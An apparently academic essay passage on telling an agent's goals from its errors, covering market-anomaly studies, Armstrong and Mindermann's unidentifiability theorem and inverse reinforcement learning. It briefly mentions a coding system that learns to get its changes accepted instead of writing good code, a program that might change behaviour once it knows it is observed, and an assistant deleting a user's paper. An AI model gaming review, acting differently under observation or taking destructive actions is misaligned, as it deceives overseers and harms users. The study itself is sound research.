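A market can be called efficient because its prices are correct or because nobody can profit from its errors, and Palm met only the second standard. Lamont and Thaler explain that if nobody can short a share, its price can be far too high without offering anyone a profit. Traders could see the error but do little about it, like the shareholders in Arbital's example who knew their chief executive was a mistake. An error can therefore persist even when everyone knows about it and many of the people involved are highly competent.

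### What happens after publication

When a journal reports that value shares earn more, investors who had overlooked this should act differently, but those who avoid the shares because they're risky have no reason to start buying them. The economist John Cochrane made this argument in 1999, writing that if the extra return is a reward for risk, then even after wide publicity "investors will not change their portfolio decisions".

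McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 published studies. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest. They compared three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap between the end of its data and publication (almost five years on average), and the years after publication. A pattern found by luck should vanish as soon as the original data end. A reward for risk should last through all three periods, and a pricing error should shrink once readers start trading on it.

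The average return was 0.58% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the difference, 32 percentage points, as a lower bound on the effect of publication, because some traders probably learned about the patterns before the journals printed them. After publication, short selling also increased in the shares that the predictors marked as overpriced, relative to the ones they marked as cheap. Returns fell less where trading was costly, which fits an error that traders correct only when doing so is profitable.

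*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) finds a similar split. It attributes roughly 12 percentage points of the total decline of about 50% to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish lucky results, and 38 to a real fall in expected returns. The timing supports this split. A lucky pattern should fade within months after the data ends, but the decline continues for about ten years.

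In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) provide something like a control group for testing whether publication caused the decline. They had a computer generate 29,000 accounting ratios without any theory and picked those that predicted returns over the same years the published studies covered. After those years, the computer's ratios kept 51% of their returns and the published predictors kept 53%. McLean and Pontiff's explanation looks weaker because patterns that mostly never appeared in a journal declined about as much as the published ones.

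It could still be right. A search through 29,000 ratios will turn up many lucky patterns, which fade for a different reason. The ratios also overlap with ideas that researchers published later, such as the low returns of companies that invest heavily. But the kinds of ratio that worked best from 1963 to 1980 kept all of their returns, on average, from 1981 to 2004, whereas lucky patterns would have faded from 1981. Their returns then fell to about 40% of the original level, which other researchers attribute to the internet and to investors learning from academic work.

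Chen and colleagues also checked how the original papers explained 199 published predictors. The papers attributed 18% to risk and 59% to mispricing, and left the rest open. The predictors attributed to risk did worse than the others after the original data ended, although they should have lasted best if the risk explanations were correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that either the journals mistook mispricing for risk or the risks were unstable.

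Someone who believes in rational pricing can argue that the risks are unstable. For instance, new kinds of fund might make a risk easier to spread, so investors would accept a smaller reward for it. They can also appeal to Martin and Nagel's model of investors who are still learning what predicts profits. Franzoni explains that the patterns in that model don't continue in new data, so learning could account for part of the drop in returns before publication. But the model also implies that the patterns should disappear completely, and McLean and Pontiff could reject that because about 40% of the average return remained after publication.

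The best reply, though, is that an article can give investors new information. If they couldn't reasonably have found the pattern themselves, changing their behaviour after reading about it shows that they lacked information, not that they had reasoned badly. The test is better at ruling out a preference for the old behaviour than at showing that the behaviour was foolish. The returns that remain after publication could be a reward for risk or could come from an error that costs too much to correct.

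### Returns on earnings days

Suppose investors expect too much from a fast-growing company. They will discover their mistake when it reports its profits, and the share price will fall that day. In a standard model with fixed risks, news about one company gives investors no reason to demand a different return on its shares. So if anomalies come from mistaken beliefs, their returns should cluster on days when companies report profits.

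Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Anomalies and News*, looked for this clustering in about 46 million daily share returns from 1979 to 2013. They gave each share a monthly score equal to the number of anomalies that favoured buying it minus the number that favoured shorting it. A share with a score of 10 earned an extra 0.04% on an ordinary day and an extra 0.25% on a day when its company announced earnings. The effect was about 50% larger than usual on days with other company news. *Anomaly Time* (2019) reports a similar pattern for nine anomalies combined, which earned an abnormal return of 7.87% a year over the first 30 days after the relevant information came out, 3.31% over the next 90 days and 0.37% over the 120 days after that.

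Anomaly returns cluster strongly on earnings days, but those days make up only 1.1% of the sample, so by these estimates only about 7% of the total anomaly return falls on them. Investors can also correct their beliefs on other days, but the test gives much less direct evidence about those.

A defender of rational pricing could argue that shares are riskier on earnings days. They do move more closely with the market then, so perhaps investors demand a higher return for holding them. Engelberg and colleagues compared shares on the same day and allowed their sensitivity to the market, and to a factor built from the anomalies, to change when companies reported. This barely changed the results. They admit that an undiscovered risk factor might still explain the pattern, but it would be an odd one. The shares that anomalies favour would have to become almost nine times as risky for a day, while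 the shares that anomalies mark as overpriced became much safer on their own earnings days.

The clustering could also come from chance. A share that happened to do well in a given month probably had good news that month, so even a meaningless pattern will seem to earn its returns on news days. Engelberg and colleagues confirmed that this happens, which undermines earlier studies that had treated clustering as proof of mispricing. They then repeated their test for each anomaly using only data later than the sample in which researchers had discovered it. Returns were still 5.6 times as high on earnings days, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

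### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Economists have also tried to measure beliefs separately from prices. Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and the companies later report the actual figures. Economists can then tell whether a forecast was too high without using a pricing model.

Engelberg and colleagues found that analysts' profit forecasts were too low for shares that anomalies predict will have high returns and too high for shares that they predict will have low returns. Relative to forecasts for other companies, these forecasts were about 4.5 cents too low and 1.7 cents too high for a $100 share. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used only data from after each anomaly's discovery period. It's hard to see how risk could cause this, because an analyst who dislikes recessions has no reason to misjudge one company's profits in a predictable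 direction.

The errors went the other way for anomalies based purely on market data, such as *momentum*, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. Here analysts were too optimistic about the favoured shares and too pessimistic about the others. So biased earnings forecasts may help explain why value shares do well, but they can't explain every anomaly.

Analysts don't set prices, so their predictable errors are compatible with rational pricing if investors know about the errors and adjust for them. The clustering of returns on earnings days suggests that at least some investors share the errors, because investors who had already adjusted for the analysts' bias wouldn't be surprised by the results.

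Researchers can ask investors directly what return they expect. In 2014 Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sets of survey answers and found that investors expected high returns after the market had risen. Standard models that forecast returns from share valuations imply that expected returns are low when prices are high. If the survey answers are honest, many investors don't have the beliefs that those models assume.

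People may mix their fears into their answers to such questions, but that doesn't explain Greenwood and Shleifer's result. In the two-state example from the previous section, investors who feared a slump priced the share as though the slump's probability were 67%, not 50%. An investor who used 67% when answering a survey would report an expected return of zero instead of 25%. If investors fully weighted their answers in this way, the expected return they reported would always equal the safe rate, so a good year for shares would not by itself raise it.

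### Testing the pricing model with old information

Researchers usually assume a pricing model and test whether the market is efficient. In *Pricing Without Mispricing*, Moskowitz and Stambaugh (2021; revised in 2025 with data up to 2024) instead test the pricing model. They assume that investors may misprice today's news but have corrected any mistakes about information they learned ten years ago. If so, a strategy that uses only such old information should earn no abnormal return under the correct pricing model, so an abnormal return means the model is wrong.

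People who believe in efficient markets have little reason to object to this assumption, because if they think prices reflect this morning's news, they must also think prices reflect news from ten years ago. The assumption also allows some shares to be mispriced. Investors may misjudge a company for decades, as long as each mistake concerns something that was recent at the time.

It is hard to find old information that still matters. If a company's exposure to risk has changed completely in ten years, sorting shares by old data is like sorting them at random, and every model will pass. Large companies' exposures change slowly enough for old forecasts to remain somewhat informative, so Moskowitz and Stambaugh used forecasts from Fama and French's three-factor model, calculated with data at least ten years old. Each month they bought the fifth of shares with the lowest old forecasts and shorted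 the fifth with the highest.

From 1968 to 2024 this strategy earned almost nothing, 0.03% a month, but the three-factor model predicted a loss of about 0.36% a month. The shares it shorted still moved more with the market and with value shares than those it bought, and the model predicts higher returns for such shares. The strategy therefore had an abnormal return of 0.39% a month, more than three standard errors above zero. Four newer models with four to six factors also failed, while the CAPM passed.

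Moskowitz and Stambaugh's explanation is that a share can keep moving with other value shares long after investors have corrected the mispricing that made it cheap. A model with a value factor may describe returns well while the mispricing lasts, then keep predicting a high return after it has gone. This is evidence against Fama and French's interpretation of the value factor as a risk.

It's much weaker evidence for the CAPM. Under the CAPM the strategy still had an estimated abnormal return of 0.24% a month, and the model passed because that estimate was only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Among large companies the estimates for the CAPM and the five-factor model were almost the same, at 0.23% and 0.26%. A model in which all shares have the same expected return also passed, and Moskowitz and Stambaugh acknowledge that the CAPM plus random noise would too. Their test can reject a pricing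 model but can't identify the right one.

Someone who thinks that value shares are risky can also avoid this conclusion. The calculation uses a single average exposure to each factor over 57 years, so, as with the CAPM, a correct model could look wrong if exposures changed during that time. Someone who wants to defend only market efficiency can give up the three-factor model and propose a risk that nobody has measured yet.

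### The same tests on other agents

Each of these tests has a general form that applies to a chess program as well as to a market. In the Palm case, *no plausible goal fits* the behaviour. If an agent pays more for something it could get for less, with extras, an observer can recognise the error without knowing what the agent wants the thing for. But the observer must know that the agent saw the two options as the same thing and could have chosen either.

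Publishing a pattern of behaviour tests whether those who learn of it change what they do. Suppose a chess program moves its queen too often, and someone shows it how many games it has lost as a result. If it stops, its goal was probably to win. If it continues, moving the queen may be one of its goals, or it may be unable to change, as traders were when they couldn't borrow Palm shares. Unlike a share price, an agent might also stop because it now knows that someone has noticed.

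The earnings-day test checks whether gains arrive when mistaken beliefs are corrected. If a chess program plays badly because it misjudges its opponent, its results should improve as it learns more about that opponent. If it's giving up points for something else it values, learning more shouldn't make it stop. The observer can also ask the program what result it expects before it moves. A program that gives up its knight, forecasts a win and loses has made a mistake or been unlucky, and repeated games can show which. If it correctly forecasts a loss when a better move was available, it probably wasn't trying to win. This second test works only if the program reports its forecasts honestly.

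Moskowitz and Stambaugh's method is to assume efficiency and test the goal. The observer picks a situation where the agent's competence isn't in doubt and checks whether its behaviour fits the goal they had in mind. A strong chess program doesn't miss a checkmate in one move, so if it keeps passing one up, the observer should stop assuming that its goal is to win. This test becomes easier to use as the agent improves, because the observer can check more situations in which the agent would almost certainly not make a mistake.

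## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Each of these tests assumes something about the agent, and observers can't avoid doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if an observer assumes nothing about how well an agent pursues its goals, even complete knowledge of its behaviour can't rule out any possible goal.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The observer tries to infer the agent's planner *p* and reward function *R* from its policy π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the agent's entire policy and exactly how its environment works, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching the agent. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

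For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that returns the policy when given the reward function. To prove this theorem, it is enough to consider a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. Because this planner returns the same policy for every reward function, an observer who sees only the policy can't rule out any goal.

Economists can rule out at least some behaviour. In the two-state market, a share price of 0.4 didn't fit any investor who prefers more money to less. An observer who doesn't know an agent's planner can't rule out any behaviour, because the planner can be any function, including one that makes the agent do the opposite of what it wants.

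Suppose a program plays a very simple kind of chess with only two situations. Either its knight is under attack or its queen is, and it can save the piece or leave it. The program saves its queen and leaves its knight. Most people would say that it wants to keep its pieces and has a blind spot about knights. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, including this one:

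- The *indifferent* planner returns this policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is always zero. The program wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The *greedy* planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the program does and 0 for anything else.
- The *anti-greedy* planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward, and the program gets −1 for doing exactly what it does.

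The ordinary explanation also has a negative, in which the program wants to lose its pieces and has a blind spot about queens.

| Explanation | Reward for saving / leaving the knight | Reward for saving / leaving the queen | Act the planner picks | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep pieces | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Worse one for the knight, better one for the queen | Leaving the knight |
| Wants to lose pieces | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Better one for the knight, worse one for the queen | Saving the queen |
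| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | This policy, whatever the reward | None |
| Greedy | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Better one | None |
| Anti-greedy | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Worse one | Both acts |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but they differ on whether the program makes no errors, one error or two. The two explanations with one error differ on which act was the error.

Behaviour doesn't even make some of these goals more likely than others. If each of the four acts is worth either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible goals. A planner assigns one of the four possible policies to each goal, so there are 4^16 planners, or about 4.3 billion. Each goal is compatible with exactly a quarter of them. An observer who considers all planners equally likely will have the same odds on the 16 goals after seeing the program's behaviour as before. To do better, the observer has to say in advance which planners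 are more likely, which is an assumption about the agent's competence.

Watching the program in more situations doesn't solve the problem either. The theorem already applies to a policy that specifies what the program does in every situation, and each explanation can be extended to fit new behaviour. Suppose we add a position where the program's rook is under attack and the program leaves it there. To fit this move, the greedy pair needs a reward for leaving rooks under attack, the indifferent planner needs one more entry, and the ordinary explanation needs a second blind spot.

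### The cost of acting on a guess

An assistant that is supposed to help an agent has to act on some view of what the agent wants, while someone who only describes the agent can leave its goal open. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In that paper, a machine receives a reward signal that may be distorted in an unknown way. An unknown planner distorts the evidence about a person's goal in much the same way.

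The result concerns *regret*, which is how much less a policy scores under a given goal than the best available policy does. Suppose the assistant acts 100 times and each act is worth between 0 and 1. For every goal *R* there is an opposite goal that values each act at 1 − *R*, so the assistant's scores under the two goals always add up to 100. Suppose also that, under the goal with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the best scores 90 and the worst 10. The worst policy under this goal then scores 90 under the opposite goal, which is the highest score possible there.

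If the assistant scores *G* under *R*, its regret is 90 − *G*. Under the opposite goal it scores 100 − *G*, so its regret is 90 − (100 − *G*) = *G* − 10. The two regrets add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more. Since no policy can have a regret above 80, the assistant always risks at least half of the worst possible regret.

The dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a similar result with a simple example. An agent gets its reward for being in one of two places but doesn't know which. No strategy has a better worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

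These are worst-case results and don't measure how often a guess will go wrong. An assistant that assumes people are far more likely to want food than to want to starve will do well on average by feeding them. The theorem means only that the assistant can't have learned this assumption from behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues don't consider their result surprising, because a signal that can be distorted in any way has no connection to the true reward.

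### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they seem silly. Scientists routinely reject silly explanations this way, and it usually works against "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of learning succeeds without assumptions.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy. If the instruction for that step takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The indifferent pair needs only the policy and an instruction to return it whatever the reward. That instruction might take another 100 bits,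 making the pair 1,000,100 bits long, at most 200 bits above the minimum. A similar calculation works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

The proof assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as finding the largest of several numbers or negating a function, take little code, as they do in most ordinary languages. But someone could design a language in which the ordinary explanation of human behaviour has the one-character description "0" and every other explanation has an extremely long one. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude such a language.

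An explanation can have close to the shortest description and still be far from the most probable. Formal versions of Occam's razor often halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely, and 200 bits are more than enough to decide between two hypotheses. Simplicity might therefore still pick out the sensible pair if it were the shortest of all. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length, which they conjecture and support with three arguments.

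The first argument is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of this effect for each product, and perhaps for each person. The second argument is that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A division into goals and biases therefore contains information about whoever made it, as well as about the agent. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the division and haven't found one.

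Human biases are detailed, so the sensible pair is long, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program for that behaviour may well contain people's actual goals and biases. The indifferent pair would then be the sensible pair plus a wrapper, which would make it slightly longer than the sensible pair. Disagreement about rationality is better evidence, because it concerns information that isn't in the policy. But choosing between 1,000 equally short accounts takes only about 10 bits, so this argument works only if there are an enormous number of them. The long search for a simple method is weak evidence, because none of the people searching had a complete record of human behaviour or the computing power to look for the shortest program.

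Armstrong and Mindermann's result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, they still fit it with a minus sign in front of each, and the minus signs add very little code. A few bits could still matter under a strict version of Occam's razor, but which pair is shorter can depend on the choice of language. Some engineers write programs that maximise a reward and others write programs that minimise a cost, so a program that always picks the lowest number may be sensibly minimising a cost or perversely minimising a reward. We can't tell which from the length of the code, because the difference lies in what the number stands for.

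Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One might also count running time, since the greedy pair looks wasteful: it has to run the agent's policy again for every act it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair still does well on such a measure, and that the other two do if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting only the goal's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but probably not mixtures of them.

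Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers goals needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the agent's goal or planner that can't come from observation alone. People often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison suits an assistant, which ought to do what the person wants, better than it suits a curious observer, because what an agent wants may be a fact about it that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

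### If the agent is optimal

Most research on inferring goals from behaviour starts by assuming that the agent is good at getting what it wants. This field is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They are those that satisfy, for every action *a*,

(*P*_π − *P_a*)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

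Here *R* lists the reward in each state, and *P*_π and *P_a* give the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy and under action *a*. *I* is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The term (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The inequality means that the agent's own choices lead to states at least as good, on average, as those it would reach through *a*.

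Many reward functions usually make the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because no choice can be a mistake when all outcomes are worth the same. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin, but they offered this as a heuristic, not as proof of the agent's real goal.

Assuming that the program is optimal does rule out some goals. In the two-situation chess game, it rules out the goal of keeping its pieces, since a program with that goal would have saved the knight. But if the program has a blind spot, an observer who assumes it is optimal will mistake the blind spot for a goal.

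*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that experiments can remove most of the remaining ambiguity if the agent is optimal. In one of its examples, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* has a reward, or perhaps another square, *y*, has a smaller one and the agent passes through it when it's on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent heads for *y* if that takes four steps or fewer and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

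If the experimenter can build any environment, a short procedure is enough to find how much the agent values each state. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many at a time, to find the agent's best and worst states. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on those two. If it is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the worst and a 70% chance of the best, that state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for every state at once. With 1,000 states, about 27 experiments would determine all the values to within 1%.

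Two reward functions that differ only in their units, like prices in dollars and cents, will still fit equally well, but the difference doesn't affect what the agent wants. Amin and Singh admit that few experimenters have such complete control, and also give a method for choosing among a limited set of environments.

The procedure would fail for an agent that misjudges probabilities. The agent might consistently accept the wrong gambles, giving the experimenter precise but wrong values. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity that experiments in more environments may not remove.

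An agent that makes random errors can reveal more about its goal than a perfect one, as long as the observer knows the pattern of the errors. In a common model, the odds of choosing one act over another are *e* raised to the power β*d*, where *d* is the difference in their value and β measures how reliable the agent is. If β is 1, the agent chooses an act it prefers by 1 unit about 73% of the time, and an act it prefers by 3 units about 95% of the time. A perfect agent would choose the preferred act every time in both cases, so its choices wouldn't show how strong the preference is. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) uses a related model of imperfect choice to resolve ambiguity that remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

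Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward an observer cannot detect from behaviour. For an optimal agent, these are all the changes that leave the same acts optimal. For the noisy agent, there are only two kinds. One adds a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. The other moves reward between the possible results of an act while keeping the average the same. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the observer only wants to know the best policy in the same environment, because the same acts are optimal under all the candidate rewards.

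Uncertainty about an agent's goals matters a great deal if the environment changes. Suppose an act leads to results A and B with equal probability, and the agent's behaviour shows that the act is worth 0.5 to it on average. A could be worth 1 and B 0, A could be worth 100 and B −99, or A could be worth −99 and B 100. If the chance of A rises to 60%, the act is worth 0.6 with the first set of values, 20.4 with the second and −19.4 with the third. An observer who could predict the agent perfectly in the old environment can't tell whether it will now seek out the act or avoid it.

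The example uses extreme values, and an observer who could rule those out would be much less uncertain. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, without such limits, even a slight change in how the environment works removes any guarantee about the inferred goal, which may then be as far from the true one as their measure allows. This is a problem for anyone who infers an AI system's goals from tests and then releases it into a slightly different environment. They also show that inferences that assume perfect optimality have no guaranteed tolerance for any departure from it.

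### Looking beyond behaviour

The theorem, the half-regret result and the simplicity result for the degenerate pairs hold for any policy, human or not. Only the conjecture depends on what humans are like, and it is less convincing for a program such as Stockfish. A search procedure together with the rules of chess takes far less code than a list of moves for every position, so a pair that contains the goal of winning could well be the shortest. There is less reason to expect this for a language model, because its developers didn't write its goals into it.

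Developers of AI systems also have evidence that the theorem leaves out. They can train copies of a chess program with different rewards, some for winning and some for losing. If the copies play accordingly, it's hard to believe that they all share a planner that ignores its reward. But this reasoning assumes that the copies share a planner, and that training gave each copy the goal its developers rewarded. A system can learn a different goal, as in DeepMind's example of a coding system that learns to get its changes accepted rather than to write good code.

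In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either one, combined with the matching belief about Bob's cards, would lead her to call.

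Someone who could read Alice's algorithm might be able to tell which goal she has. One version of the algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it's above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it's below half. But the reader has to know that the number labelled "chance of winning" is Alice's estimate of that chance. The label doesn't guarantee this, and if the algorithm is in a brain, there are no labels to read.

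Armstrong develops this point in the essay *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation, and *white-box* knowledge covers its algorithm. *Structured white-box* knowledge also covers what the parts of the algorithm are for, such as which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for choosing the right labels for its parts. In a diagram where two modules feed into a third that selects actions, you could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the structure. You could also label almost the whole agent "action selector" and leave the other two modules as mere channels. This second labelling is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than the sensible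 one because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between modules.

Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about what makes something a preference. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in a person's preferences often comes with a personal crisis. Each assumption excludes some of the bad labellings. Armstrong hopes that a few will be enough, but accepts that beliefs, preferences and biases may be so tangled that even many examples could not separate them.

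One commenter questioned whether preferences need to be a separate part of the algorithm, suggesting that observers might instead calculate them from its parts. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and that a programmer's own labels might not be the most useful ones. This makes the need for an assumption clearer, since observers have to choose what to calculate.

Another reply was that goals make descriptions shorter. When two ice hockey teams switch ends after the first period, a description that separates what each team wants from how it plays only has to change which net each team is aiming at, while one that mixes the two has to change almost everywhere. If people find this separation useful, an AI system studying them probably will too. Armstrong answered that humans have a built-in ability to think about other minds, which may make the separation seem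 simpler to us than it would to a system without that ability. Whether it really is simpler was a question "worth digging into empirically".

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong also argues that predicting people and finding out what they want are different tasks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we treat things as rational agents in order to predict them. Armstrong wants to know people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and a model can predict someone very well without giving a good account of their preferences.

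Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and has nothing left to predict, but a real observer has seen only part of it and can test an account of the agent's goal against new behaviour. In the hockey example, an account that correctly predicts what happens after the teams switch ends passes a test that a list of past moves could not. An indifferent planner can match that prediction only by copying the account, with an instruction like "do what a team that wanted to score in the other net would do". This doesn't refute the proof, but it is a good reason to take the original account more seriously than the copy.

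## Inferring goals by assuming how competent the agent is

Behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors, so an observer has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goal. Observers usually assume that the agent favours better acts but sometimes makes mistakes, and they use a single number to represent how rarely it does. They can then infer the goal with simple arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on that number, and observers of a superhuman agent will be tempted to set it high.

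### One number for competence

The model of random errors from the previous section is known as the *noisily rational* model. It makes the probability of each act proportional to

exp(β × value),

where the value is the act's expected value under the agent's goal and β is again the measure of competence. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random.

In an invented example, an agent has two options and takes the one that is 2 units worse under the goal the observer expects. The same act is 2 units better under a rival goal, to which the observer had given a 1% chance. If β is 1, the agent would take this act 12% of the time under the expected goal and 88% of the time under the rival, so the act is about 7.4 (*e*²) times as likely under the rival. Bayes' rule raises the odds on the rival from 1:99 to 7.4:99, a probability of about 7%. If β is 5, the act is about 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) times as likely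 under the rival, and the rival's probability rises to 99.6%.

| What the observer assumes | Chance of the act under the expected goal | Chance under the rival goal | Probability of the rival goal after the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 12% | 88% | 7% |
| β = 2 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 36% |
| β = 5 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 99.6% |
| β = 5, with a 1% chance of a blind spot | 0.5% | 99.5% | 67% |
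| β = 5, with a 10% chance of a blind spot | 5% | 95% | 16% |

In the first four rows, the observer sees the same act and starts with the same 1% chance, so the results differ only because the assumed competence does. Someone who believes an agent is superhuman will set β high and treat almost any apparent error as evidence of an unknown goal.

The rival goal's initial probability matters too. If it is one in a million, the act raises it only to about 2%, even when β is 5. A low initial probability helps restrain observers who invent a goal after seeing the act, since they can make that goal fit perfectly.

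An observer who is also unsure how competent the agent is will mostly conclude from the act that the agent is less able than they thought. If they think β is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the act raises the rival's probability to just 14% but cuts the probability that β is 5 from 50% to 7%.

The last two rows allow for a blind spot, a kind of situation in which the agent has no skill and chooses at random. A 1% chance that this situation is one reduces the rival's probability from 99.6% to 67%. Greater skill elsewhere can't raise it above 67%, even if β is infinite. Even game programs that beat every human can have blind spots, so a chance of zero is hard to justify.

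Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that assuming the wrong β does no harm if the observer sees the agent's whole policy and considers every possible reward function. An observer who assumes that β is 1 when it is 5 will infer values five times too large but will still rank all policies correctly. β mattered a great deal in the example above because the observer compared two goals of fixed size using a single act.

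Skalse and Abate also show that an observer who only wants to find the best policy can tolerate many kinds of error, as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. This condition fails in any situation where the agent usually chooses a worse action.

### Errors that follow a pattern

People's errors often have a pattern. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI assistant that reached this conclusion might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

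If the observer knows the pattern in the agent's errors, they can include it in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation. A reward that is *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. Such an agent may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

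In one test, their program was given three of a person's choices about where to eat. The person ate at a doughnut shop twice and once took a longer route to a vegetarian café. The program calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour could be explained as a way to avoid temptation. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as a random mistake.

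Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, of whom 54% chose the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this can't be distinguished from an even split. The result shows that many people don't simply count choices, but it only weakly supports the program's answer. The diner was also fictional, so nobody could check which food they really preferred.

In another experiment, people didn't know whether the diner had accurate information. Some explained a detour by saying the diner had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program also rated false beliefs and different preferences as more likely than temptation, because temptation explains the detour only if the café is better than the doughnut shop by just the right amount.

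A known bias can help the observer infer an agent's goals. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational agent near a hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards is larger, so the observer can't tell which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward. But observers of a new kind of AI system have no catalogue of its biases like the one psychologists have spent decades compiling for humans.

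### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn an agent's biases for itself. They simulated 12 agents in small grids, each with seven squares that gave or took away reward. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Half of the agents also made random errors. A neural network tried to infer the rewards from the agents' behaviour. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward someone would collect by pursuing the inferred goal.

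| How the program treated the agent's planning | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the goals, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the goals, without that start | 2.6% |

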